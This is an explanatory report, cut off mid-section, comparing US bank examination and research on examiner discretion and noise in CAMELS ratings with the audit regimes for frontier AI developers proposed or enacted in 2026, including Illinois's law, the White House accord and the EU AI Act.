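# What studies of bank examiner behavior predict for the reliability of AI audit regimes

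## How does bank examination work in the United States?

Bank examiners are public employees who regularly inspect banks to judge whether they are financially sound, competently run and compliant with the law. Their work is meant to protect depositors and the public fund that insures their money. In the United States, each full examination ends in a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), known as the CAMELS rating after the initials of its six parts. More than 8,500 institutions, including credit unions, receive these ratings, according to *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

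Legislators have begun to require audits of companies that develop artificial intelligence, but almost no evidence exists on how reliable these audits are. The record of bank examinations is relevant because examiners have applied one rulebook to thousands of banks for decades, and economists have used the results to measure how much an examination's outcome depends on the examiner or agency conducting it. Interpreting these measurements requires knowing how an examination works.

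### Who examines which bank

A US bank needs a licence, called a charter, from either the federal government or a state, and the charter largely determines who examines the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, examines national banks, which have federal charters. Both the state's banking department and one federal agency examine a state bank. That agency is the Federal Reserve, the central bank, if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System. Otherwise it is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and bears the cost when a bank fails.

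The US system of bank supervision developed piecemeal. *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (Mullin 2019) traces it to the Civil War. Until then, only the states supervised banks. Congress created the OCC in 1863, largely to help pay for the war, since national banks had to hold government bonds. Many bankers thought the national standards too strict and did not seek national charters, so in 1865 Congress put a 10 percent tax on notes issued by state banks, and most state banks converted. Checking accounts, which were not taxed, later made state charters attractive again. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, after a string of banking panics, and the FDIC in 1933. The political compromise behind the FDIC apparently ruled out taking powers from any existing agency, so it became a third federal supervisor.

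Bank charters once differed considerably in what they allowed a bank to do, but most of those differences have gone. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that many observers now think banks choose charters by direct cost and by how accessible they expect the supervisor to be. The OCC and most state agencies are funded by fees from the banks they supervise and do not pay for bank failures. Mullin describes some critics who regard this as the weak point of the system.

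### One examination from start to finish

*Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), a chapter of the FDIC's examiners' manual, sets out the routine for FDIC staff when it is the agency's turn to examine a small state bank outside the Federal Reserve System.

An examination starts well before anyone visits the bank. Every quarter the bank files a Call Report, a standard set of figures on its loans, capital and income, and FDIC staff run these through statistical monitoring systems. They also watch for less formal signs of trouble, such as infighting among directors, unusually high salaries, advertisements offering depositors more than the market rate, or an anonymous tip. About halfway between two examinations, the agency contacts a well-rated bank's management to ask what has changed.

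A field supervisor normally calls the bank to announce an examination at least 90 days before it starts. Unannounced examinations need the approval of the FDIC's regional director and usually involve banks already in trouble. Six to eight weeks before the start date, the lead examiner, whom the FDIC calls the examiner-in-charge, talks to management about the bank's business and risks. The lead examiner uses this conversation and the bank's documents to set the scope, deciding which areas the team will study closely and which it will review lightly. No formula determines that choice, though the lead examiner is supposed to consult a supervisor. Since August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC have directed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Sanneh (2026), *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*.

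On the first day, the team meets senior managers and asks for whatever is still missing. Examiners read as much as they can off-site, so they use the visit partly to talk to people and partly to test whether the bank's records are reliable.

Much of that testing happens in the loan review. Examiners pull a sample of loans and write a short sheet on each one, giving the facts that support either a pass or an adverse classification. The adverse classes are Substandard, Doubtful and Loss, in order of increasing severity. The sample size depends on how well the bank seems to control its risks. Once testing has shown that the internal controls work, examiners may rely on the bank's own reports for much of the rest. Managers join the discussion of the loans and can dispute an adverse classification while it is still a draft. The agencies have written optional standard question sets for this and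 other areas, which begin with a core analysis and go deeper only where the examiner finds significant weaknesses.

Toward the end of an examination, the lead examiner tells senior management the major findings so that the bank can supply more information before those findings are settled. At the exit meeting, the bank hears about every deficiency that the written report will list. The lead examiner discloses the proposed ratings and explains that they are tentative until the FDIC's regional director or a deputy approves them. If the proposed rating is 3 or worse, the examiner generally clears it with the regional office before discussing it with the bank. The bank's directors then read and sign the report, which remains the FDIC's property and which they may not publish.

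One examiner forms the verdict, a superior reviews it, and the bank can contest it at several points in the process, which is hidden from the public.

### The rating and what it costs

Examiners grade each bank on six components. Capital adequacy covers the bank's own funds, which absorb losses before depositors are hurt. Asset quality depends mainly on whether borrowers will repay. Management covers the competence of the directors and executives, especially in controlling risk. Earnings are the bank's profits, liquidity is its ability to find cash when customers want it, and sensitivity to market risk is its exposure to changes in interest rates and prices. Supervisors have used the system since 1979 and added sensitivity to market risk in 1996.

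They also give a single overall grade, the composite rating. The FDIC defines the five grades roughly as follows.

| Composite | Condition of the bank | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, minor weaknesses only | None beyond routine |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, moderate weaknesses that management can and will correct | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses, failure unlikely | Closer supervision, possibly enforcement |
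| 4 | Unsafe practices or conditions, failure a distinct possibility | Formal enforcement in most cases |
| 5 | Critically deficient, failure highly probable | Constant attention; the bank needs outside help to survive |

Examiners use judgment to set the composite rather than averaging the components. They may weight some components more heavily than others, and they give special consideration to management. A bank with five 2s and one 3 averages about 2.2, but the definitions permit a composite of either 2 or 3. Silicon Valley Bank, whose collapse in 2023 set off a regulatory crisis, had this profile. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) report in *Noisy Experts?* that its 3 was in management, and that its composite was also 3 because its examiners put so much weight on that component.

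Supervisors treat ratings of 1 and 2 as satisfactory and 3 or higher as a problem, so the step from 2 to 3 is especially important. When a bank newly drops to 3, the FDIC gives its chief executive a letter, at or before the exit meeting, with instructions to stabilize the bank. The bank then needs the regional director's non-objection before any transaction that would materially change its balance sheet, for example through rapid growth. The lead examiner also meets with the full board, whereas a bank rated 1 or 2 might go three years without such a meeting.

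Supervisors can also demand corrections. Informal actions are milder and rely on a commitment by the bank, for instance in a memorandum of understanding. Formal actions include cease-and-desist orders, the removal of senior managers and, at the extreme, the end of the bank's deposit insurance.

The composite rating helps determine a bank's deposit insurance premium and its access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, and it affects approvals for mergers and new branches. Mullin notes that a worse rating also brings higher supervisory fees and more frequent examinations. Agarwal and colleagues note in *Noisy Experts?* that banks with a composite of 3 or worse generally respond by building up capital and lending less, so a rating that is too harsh also hurts the bank's borrowers.

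On 4 December 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies coordinate their standards, finished a revision of CAMELS that keeps the basic structure and ties the ratings more closely to material financial risks (FFIEC, 2026). It has recommended that its members adopt the new version. OCC examiners will use the old one until the OCC adopts the revision, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

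### The calendar

A 1991 law requires federal supervisors to examine each bank on-site every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and in good condition. A bank in good condition has, among other things, ample capital, a rating of 1 or 2 both overall and for management, and no formal enforcement action in progress. The size limit has changed repeatedly. It was $500 million in assets in 2007, and in September 2026 it rose from $3 billion to $6 billion, as the agencies announced in the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026). The agencies expect up to 188 more banks to qualify (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

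State banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and they used to face an examination from each in the same year. To reduce that burden, the Riegle Community Development and Regulatory Improvement Act of 1994 required the FFIEC to write guidelines on when a federal agency may accept a state examination in place of its own. The guidelines came out in 1995. From then on, the state could examine a bank in one cycle and the FDIC or the Federal Reserve in the next. Much of the best research relies on these alternating examinations.

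A federal agency does not have to accept the state's work. The FDIC considers the state agency's budget, staffing and training, and whether its report contains enough for a reviewer to reach an independent conclusion on every component. It also accepts alternation only for banks rated 1 or 2 and for those rated 3 that are stable or improving. Alternation spread quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found it was pervasive in the vast majority of states by early 1996, with most handovers between agencies four to eight quarters apart. They excluded the roughly one-tenth of eligible banks that never alternated, many of which were unusual or newly founded.

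### Why economists study bank examiners

The ideal way to test whether inspectors are consistent is to send two of them to the same firm on the same day without letting them confer. Banking agencies don't do this for routine examinations, but the system comes close in several ways.

Bank examination in the United States produces many ratings on a common scale, and each bank gets a new one every year or so. Researchers can compare each rating with the bank's Call Reports, which contain much of the financial data the examiner saw. They can also use the component ratings to study whether two examiners disagree about a bank's condition or only about which parts of it matter most.

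The assignment of supervisors is also close to random. Under alternation, state and federal agencies take turns examining a bank on a schedule that doesn't depend on its health. Federal examiners are harsher than state examiners toward the same banks, and chance differences in timing are an implausible explanation. The agencies also rotate lead examiners among banks within a state or region, subject to workload. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal and colleagues) tested whether tough examiners were getting the weaker banks, and found that an examiner's toughness at other banks was not correlated with the observable health of the bank in question or with how its existing loans went on to perform.

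Finally, later bank failures and loan losses give some indication of who was right. But a harsh rating can change the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that gets a 3, cuts its lending and survives may have been in danger, or may have been fine anyway. The performance of loans made before the examination is a cleaner test, since the rating can hardly have affected how the bank chose them.

Bank ratings are confidential, so research depends on people with access to them. *Inconsistent Regulators* and *Noisy Experts?* each have a Federal Reserve economist among their authors. The research also mostly leaves out the largest banks. Dedicated staff examine some large or complex banks throughout the year, and the biggest banks have no regular rotation of examiners. The banks in *Noisy Experts?* hold about 32 percent of the banking sector's assets.

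Four terms from this research recur in everything that follows.

**Discretion** is the part of a rating that the bank's observable condition does not predict. Researchers estimate the rating that banks with similar figures usually get and subtract it from the one the examiner gave:

discretion = actual rating − predicted rating

If a bank's figures point to 2.1 and the examiner gives a 3, discretion is +0.9, and the plus sign means tougher than expected.

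**Soft information** is knowledge that is hard to put into numbers. For example, an examiner may notice that nobody at the bank dares to contradict the chief executive, which a Call Report would not show.

**Leniency** is a tendency to give better ratings than others would give the same bank. An examiner who gives a 2 to banks that most colleagues would rate 3 is lenient, even if the reasons sound good in each case.

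**Noise** is variation in verdicts that comes from differences among the judges rather than the cases. Suppose two banks both deserve a rating of 2, but a lenient examiner gives one a 1 and a strict examiner gives the other a 3. The average rating is correct, but the first bank escapes attention it should have had, and the second cuts its lending for no good reason.

A single rating cannot show whether an examiner's discretion reflects noise or insight. An examiner who marks a bank down after a worrying conversation with its chief executive is using discretion and may well be right. But if lead examiners rotate almost at random, those working in the same state and period should encounter worrying chief executives about equally often. When one examiner's ratings are higher than predicted at bank after bank, the difference has to come from the examiner.

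## Who would audit AI developers under the laws and proposals of 2026?

Bank examiners work for the government, and their agency assigns them to banks. Under most American plans for auditing AI developers, the developer instead hires and pays a private auditor. Illinois law requires such audits from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Two members of Congress have drafted a bill under which the federal government would license the auditors. In the European Union, officials can evaluate the models themselves.

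The laws and proposals differ in who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the standard, who reads the full report and what happens after a bad finding. Each difference affects how far the evidence from banks applies.

### The Illinois law

Illinois became the third state to regulate the largest AI developers, after California and New York, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The Senate had passed it 52 to 5 in May, and the House had passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as the Illinois law's main step beyond the other two. Latham & Watkins' client guide, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), sets out the audit rules in detail.

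The Illinois law applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, need an audit. The law covers developers without an office in Illinois if they deploy or operate a frontier model there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the similar laws of the three states amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer these models everywhere.

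The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The duty to publish a safety framework also starts in January 2028, so the first audits will probably examine commitments that have just become binding in Illinois.

**What the auditor judges.** The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. Much of the law requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses, how it reduces risks before releasing a model, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute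 materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

The state therefore decides which subjects a framework covers, and the developer supplies most of the content. Two developers could both pass while holding themselves to very different limits. A cautious company that misses an ambitious target could get a worse report than a lax one that meets an easy target.

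Bank examiners disagree with each other, but they grade every bank on the same scale. An Illinois audit will produce an opinion on substantial compliance and a list of "material deviations", probably for only a few companies each year. With so few opinions and no common scale, economists could not estimate auditors' discretion as they have for bank examiners, so an unusually lenient auditor would be hard to detect.

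The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment conditional on the audit's results. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular verdict outright, but the auditor still wants to be hired again the following year, an incentive that has distorted audits in other industries. Latham & Watkins describe no limit on changing auditors and no duty to explain a change.

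It is also unclear how far the ban on financial interests extends. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would plainly violate it, but a firm that also sold the developer safety advice might not. The audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that its staff have, so legislators evidently expected some conflicts to remain.

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The law does not require auditors to be licensed, so the developer is the first to judge whether a candidate is qualified. Latham & Watkins expects the pool to be small at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence from the developers. The firm suggests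 that developers also consider companies that audit cybersecurity or algorithms, which could build up the expertise by 2028.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable, but an auditor who leaves with few notes can't easily show anyone else how it reached its verdict, and a second auditor would have little to check.

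The report has to explain each material deviation and recommend improvements. It also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It lists the people who worked on the audit and describes their methods. The lead auditor signs it, and its conclusions, unlike a lead examiner's ratings, don't need an official's approval.

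Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The developer does the redacting itself and must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

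Latham & Watkins mention no right for the state to demand the unredacted report. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, since the retention rule would otherwise have little purpose, but the state would first need a reason to sue. Confidentiality doesn't fully explain this apparent omission, because the law exempts certain information from the state's Freedom of Information Act, and legislators could presumably have protected a full report in the same way.

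Bank supervisors see full examination reports, which are not shown to the public. In Illinois, both officials and the public will depend on a version of the audit report that the AI developer has edited.

The law attaches no automatic penalty to a bad audit report. Only the attorney general can sue under it, for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, depending on severity. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Because the report's summary is public, embarrassment may be a stronger sanction than the fine. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can act on a bad rating without going to court.

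The Illinois agency can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer that follows the federal rules counts as complying with the Illinois law. If Congress or a federal agency creates a suitable regime, developers could choose between the two, much as banks choose between state and national charters. The more strictly the agency interprets "substantially equivalent", the less room developers would have for regulatory shopping.

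### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

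The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on several, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and it will "aim" for the board committee to meet and review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

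The companies will thus hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and the companies set those standards themselves. Under the accord, they also "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" (Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*), so any common standard would also come from the companies under audit.

Even the auditor's task is somewhat vague. In September it was to assess whether a company's control and monitoring systems were operating as intended. The December statement has the companies "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", which could give the auditor a broader, continuous job or could assign the monitoring only to the internal team.

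The accord has no penalties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". The signatories left open the possibility of the steps later becoming law. For now, a company that receives a bad report answers to its own board, and the accord's four commitments don't include publishing the report or sending it to the government.

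The accord could still influence the Illinois audits. Firms that start work in early 2027 will have about a year's experience before the state's requirement begins, and developers may keep them if few others qualify. These firms could then carry habits formed under the voluntary accord into the legally required audits, including what scope they consider normal and how much they write down.

### Disclosure without audits

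California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with thresholds similar to those in Illinois. Developers must report most incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Penalties reach $1 million in California, while New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

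Neither California nor New York requires an audit. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but they decide what that use involves. Each state therefore learns of outside evaluators' findings mainly through the developer's account. Cooley (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move from relying on companies' own documents to independent verification.

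### Evaluation by the European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a more direct role. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or when the office is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The office can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation.

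The Commission chooses the evaluators and doesn't depend on fees from the developer. It can require a company to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Of all the arrangements in force or in preparation, the European Commission's power to evaluate models under the EU AI Act looks most like bank supervision. But Article 92 sets no regular schedule like the one for bank examinations. If the Commission mostly evaluates models it is already worried about, its findings will reveal little about whether two evaluators would judge an ordinary model the same way.

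### Draft federal audits

DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, by one Republican and one Democratic legislator, as it stood in July 2026. The federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large frontier developers would hire to perform audits. The draft had not been introduced as a bill, so any part of it could still change. Virginia has gone no further than SB 384, which directs state officials to study whether a system of verification organizations is feasible and what effects it would have.

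The table compares the plans with US bank examination.

| Regime | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who reads the full report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examination | Supervising agency | The bank, through fees, or the agency | Agencies | Agency and the bank's directors | Closer supervision, higher insurance premiums, enforcement |
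| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | State sets the topics, developer writes the framework | Developer and auditor; state gets a redacted copy | Public summary; possible lawsuit, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developers | Developer, including its board committee | The company should fix the problem; no penalty |
| EU AI Act | Commission | Commission | EU law | Commission | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model; fines up to 3 percent of turnover |
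| California and New York | No required audit | No required audit | State sets the topics, developer writes the framework | No required report | Penalties only for breaking the disclosure rules |
| Great American AI Act (draft, July 2026) | Developer, from licensed organizations | Developer | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Federal licensing would limit which auditors a developer could hire, but the developer would still choose among them. Banks have a roughly similar choice between state and national charters, though changing auditors is likely to be much easier than changing charters. The effect of licensing would depend on whether the government compared auditors' verdicts and acted against lenient auditors.

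### Licensed verifiers or public inspectors

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark make an influential case for licensed private oversight. They argue that legislators and regulators lack the specialized knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation doesn't make companies answerable to the public. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to pursue them, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. They expect competition among the private regulators to produce better methods of oversight.

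Competition among private regulators could also reward the one that scrutinizes developers least. Hadfield and Clark's scheme relies on the government to monitor the private regulators' results and withdraw licences where necessary, so officials would still need enough expertise to recognize a poor audit.

Avani Desai makes a narrower case for professional standards (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI audits, so rules that favor accredited auditors would probably bring it business. But she identifies a real weakness in the White House accord, which does not define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. An auditor might accept a scope that leaves out the largest risks, or review controls it had helped design.

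Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work starts, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. She also argues that an audit needs both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to test a company's internal controls. These measures might make audits more consistent, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.

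In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compare nine auditing regimes from other industries and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI audits, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. They cite the size of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. They would leave governance and security checks, and tests that need only a model's outputs, to private auditors under public oversight.

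That division would cost a lot of public money. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for AI audits, on the model of nuclear safety. European plans have been smaller. One set of recommendations on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's law, supports enlarging the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and describes a need for many more exceptionally qualified staff.

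## How much does a rating depend on which examiner is assigned?

An audit's verdict may depend on which auditor does the work, whether the auditor works for the government or a private firm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate in *Noisy Experts?* that a US bank deserving a 2 has a 4.2 percent chance, at each examination, of getting a 3 or worse because of the lead examiner it is assigned. The risk is small for one bank in one year, but it recurs with every examination, and a 3 is expensive. The estimate comes from a simulation with some debatable inputs.

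### Measuring an examiner's toughness

The data cover 13,020 examinations between 1998 and early 2020, headed by 2,272 lead examiners. Most of the banks were small, and the median had $184 million in assets, but a few were large regional banks such as First Republic. About 11 percent of the composite ratings were 3 or worse.

Agarwal and colleagues first ran a regression to predict the rating that each bank's figures would normally earn:

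Ratingᵢⱼᵣₜ = β·Xᵢₜ + γᵣₜ + εᵢⱼᵣₜ

Here i is the bank, j the lead examiner, r the state and t the quarter. X is a set of bank figures covering capital, loan growth, profitability, late and non-performing loans, costs relative to revenue, and size. They date from the last quarter-end before the examination finished, so the examiner could have seen them. The term γ is a separate constant for each state in each quarter, which absorbs anything that moves ratings across a whole state at once, such as a local property slump. The remainder, ε, is the examiner's discretion.

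Because of γ, the regression compares examiners only with colleagues who worked in the same state at the same time. If every examiner in Ohio were equally too lenient, the regression would not show it. The method therefore measures consistency among examiners, who could all agree and still be wrong about every bank.

Directional discretion is an examiner's average deviation from the predicted rating, counting deviations above and below as positive and negative, so it shows how tough or lenient the examiner tends to be. Absolute discretion is the average size of those deviations, regardless of direction. An examiner who always lands 0.2 above the prediction has a directional discretion of 0.2 and an absolute discretion of 0.2. An examiner who lands 0.4 above it at half the banks and 0.4 below it at the rest has a directional discretion of 0 and an absolute discretion of 0.4. Banks could learn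 what to expect from the first examiner but not from the second.

Examiners can only give whole grades, which inflates these numbers. If the prediction is 2.3 and the examiner gives a 2, the formula records 0.3 of discretion even though 2 is the nearest available grade. Agarwal and colleagues correct for this by first rounding the prediction to a whole grade, which cuts average absolute discretion from 0.24 to about 0.12. After rounding, the gap is nearly always zero or one, so an average of 0.12 means that roughly one examination in eight ends a grade away from the one predicted from the bank's figures.

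### Telling noise from soft information

Near-random assignment is what lets researchers separate an examiner's habits from real differences between banks. Agarwal and colleagues write the discretion in a single case as

d = s + e

where s is the adjustment that the soft information about the bank warrants, and e is the error that the examiner adds. If examiners draw their banks by something close to a lottery, s should average zero over each examiner's banks. The examiner's average d then approaches the average e, and the spread between examiners' averages measures noise. It is a conservative measure, because an examiner who is too harsh at one bank and too soft at the next adds noise that also averages away.

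Random assignment evens out the differences between examiners' banks only over many exams, and the average lead examiner appears in the data only about six times. Some examiners will look tough because they happened to draw banks with hidden problems. Empirical Bayes shrinkage, a standard statistical correction for this kind of luck, reduces the standard deviation of examiners' average toughness from 0.163 to 0.135 of a grade.

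Two critics question how clean the separation is. Repullo (2025), in *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise*, argues that it is impossible because soft information is itself an imperfect signal of a bank's condition. He is right about single ratings and probably about absolute discretion, since an examiner who strays far from the prediction may be paying closer attention to what the figures leave out. His objection is weaker against examiner averages, because his own alternative model has to add a bias term to explain why some examiners are tougher than others.

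Rimmy Tomy of the University of Chicago, discussing another study of supervisory ratings, notes that the remainder from such a regression also contains measurement error and the effects of any variables the researchers left out. These would inflate absolute discretion too. They would distort the comparison between examiners only if the missing variables were linked to particular examiners across banks, for instance if one examiner always got the banks with bad computer systems. Agarwal and colleagues can't rule this out entirely, but their results changed very little when they added squared terms and interactions between the bank figures to the regression.

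### How large the differences are

A rating depends mostly on the bank. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found in *Bank Supervision as Information Production* that earlier ratings, financial figures and market data explain 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings of bank holding companies, the firms that own banks.

*Noisy Experts?* reports a standard deviation of 0.135 between examiners, compared with 0.48 for a single bank's ratings over time. Agarwal and colleagues describe the examiner's share as about a quarter. Statisticians usually divide up variation by squaring the standard deviations, which makes the share about 8 percent. Both figures correctly describe the same result. Federal examiners are tougher on average, but the agency explains little of the spread between individuals, because ratings differ as widely among federal examiners alone, and among state examiners alone,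 as they do across the whole sample.

Differences between examiners matter most near the line between 2 and 3. To estimate how often they change a rating, Agarwal and colleagues assumed that a bank deserving a 2 has an exact hidden score between 2.0 and 3.0, most likely near the middle. They added a random examiner error with a standard deviation of 0.135, dropped the decimals and repeated this a million times. In 4.2 percent of the draws the bank got a 3 or worse, and in 5.0 percent it got an undeserved 1. If its examiner was among the toughest quarter, the bank had a 13.7 percent chance of a rating worse than 2.

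In the actual data, 7.9 percent of banks rated 2 get a 3 or worse at the next examination. Chance differences in which examiner is assigned could account for about half of these downgrades, although this estimate compares a simulated number with an observed one.

One result in *Noisy Experts?* suggests that the 4.2 percent error rate is too high. When an examiner's ratings at other banks ran one grade above prediction, the rating of the bank in question was only 0.19 of a grade higher. If most of the measured toughness were a lasting trait, as a spread of 0.135 implies, the increase should be more than half a grade. There may be technical reasons for the gap, but a lasting spread of about 0.08 would fit the result better. With that spread, the same simulation gives an error rate of about 2.4 percent.

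The simulation also leaves out the error that depositors have most reason to fear, in which a bank that deserves a 3 gets a 2. Healthy banks outnumber unhealthy ones in the data by about eight to one, so if similar numbers are misrated in each direction, an unhealthy bank is several times more likely to be misrated than a healthy one.

A more direct test compares the ratings when a state and a federal agency examine the same bank at the same time and write separate reports. Agarwal and colleagues excluded these examinations from their main sample but analyzed them in the revised version of their study. According to Repullo's summary of that version, the two agencies disagreed on the composite rating in 28 percent of cases and on the management rating in 31 percent. These figures are much higher than 4.2 percent partly because they count every disagreement, including those caused by the habitual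 difference between state and federal agencies. Simultaneous examinations are also unusual, so the banks may not be typical.

### Why trained examiners disagree

Inexperience is unlikely to be the main explanation. Examiners train on the job for at least a year and stay for about 14 years on average, and those in the sample who had led more examinations were, if anything, tougher and further from the predictions.

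Agarwal and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how examiners combine the six component grades into one composite grade. They estimated the weights by regressing the composite on the components. Management gets 49 percent of the weight, asset quality 15, capital 12 and earnings 11, and liquidity and sensitivity to market risk share the rest. After the 2008 financial crisis, the weight on management rose to 56 percent.

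The management rating is also among the hardest to predict from a bank's financial figures. It requires examiners to judge, for example, how well the directors oversee the bank and whether one person dominates it. So half of the overall rating depends on judgments that reasonable people disagree about.

Examiners also weight the components differently. Compared with the most lenient quarter of examiners, the toughest quarter put 37 percent more weight on management, 81 percent more on sensitivity to market risk, and 22 percent less on earnings. Two examiners can therefore give a bank the same component ratings but different composite ratings. In this invented example, the two sets of weights differ on those three components by about as much as the real ones do.

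| Component | Grade, both examiners | Weight, examiner A | Weight, examiner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Asset quality | 2 | 20% | 15% |
| Management | 3 | 35% | 48% |
| Earnings | 2 | 15% | 12% |
| Liquidity | 2 | 10% | 6% |
| Sensitivity to market risk | 3 | 5% | 9% |
| **Weighted average** | | **2.40** | **2.57** |
| **Composite after rounding** | | **2** | **3** |

Real examiners don't calculate the composite this way, but their ratings are roughly what they would be if they did. Examiner A's bank carries on as before, while examiner B's bank gets a letter from the regulator and needs permission to grow quickly. Further fact-finding would not settle the disagreement, because both examiners have the same facts.

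*Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), the retitled revision of the study, adds that examiners use judgment even on the more objective components, such as capital. The two effects therefore compound, because examiners differ somewhat on the grades and also differ on how much each grade should count.

Examiners were also more likely to give a bank a bad rating if they had given one to the previous bank on their schedule. The link remained after Agarwal and colleagues accounted for each examiner's general toughness, and it vanished when they randomly shuffled the order of the examinations. The banks' own figures showed almost no such pattern from one visit to the next. An examiner coming from a troubled bank may expect trouble at the next one, or may be in a bad mood.

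In 2026 federal regulators proposed changing CAMELS to favor quantifiable financial measures over subjective risks (Alix 2026, *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*). This should reduce disagreement among examiners about management, but it won't do much about disagreement over how to weight the components unless the agencies also limit how examiners combine them.

### What a tough examiner does to a bank

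Agarwal and colleagues also used the random assignment of examiners to measure the effect of a worse rating. They compared banks whose examiners had been tough on other banks with similar banks in the same state and quarter whose examiners had been lenient. Simply comparing banks with good and bad ratings can't show whether the rating reduced lending, because weak banks both get bad ratings and cut their lending.

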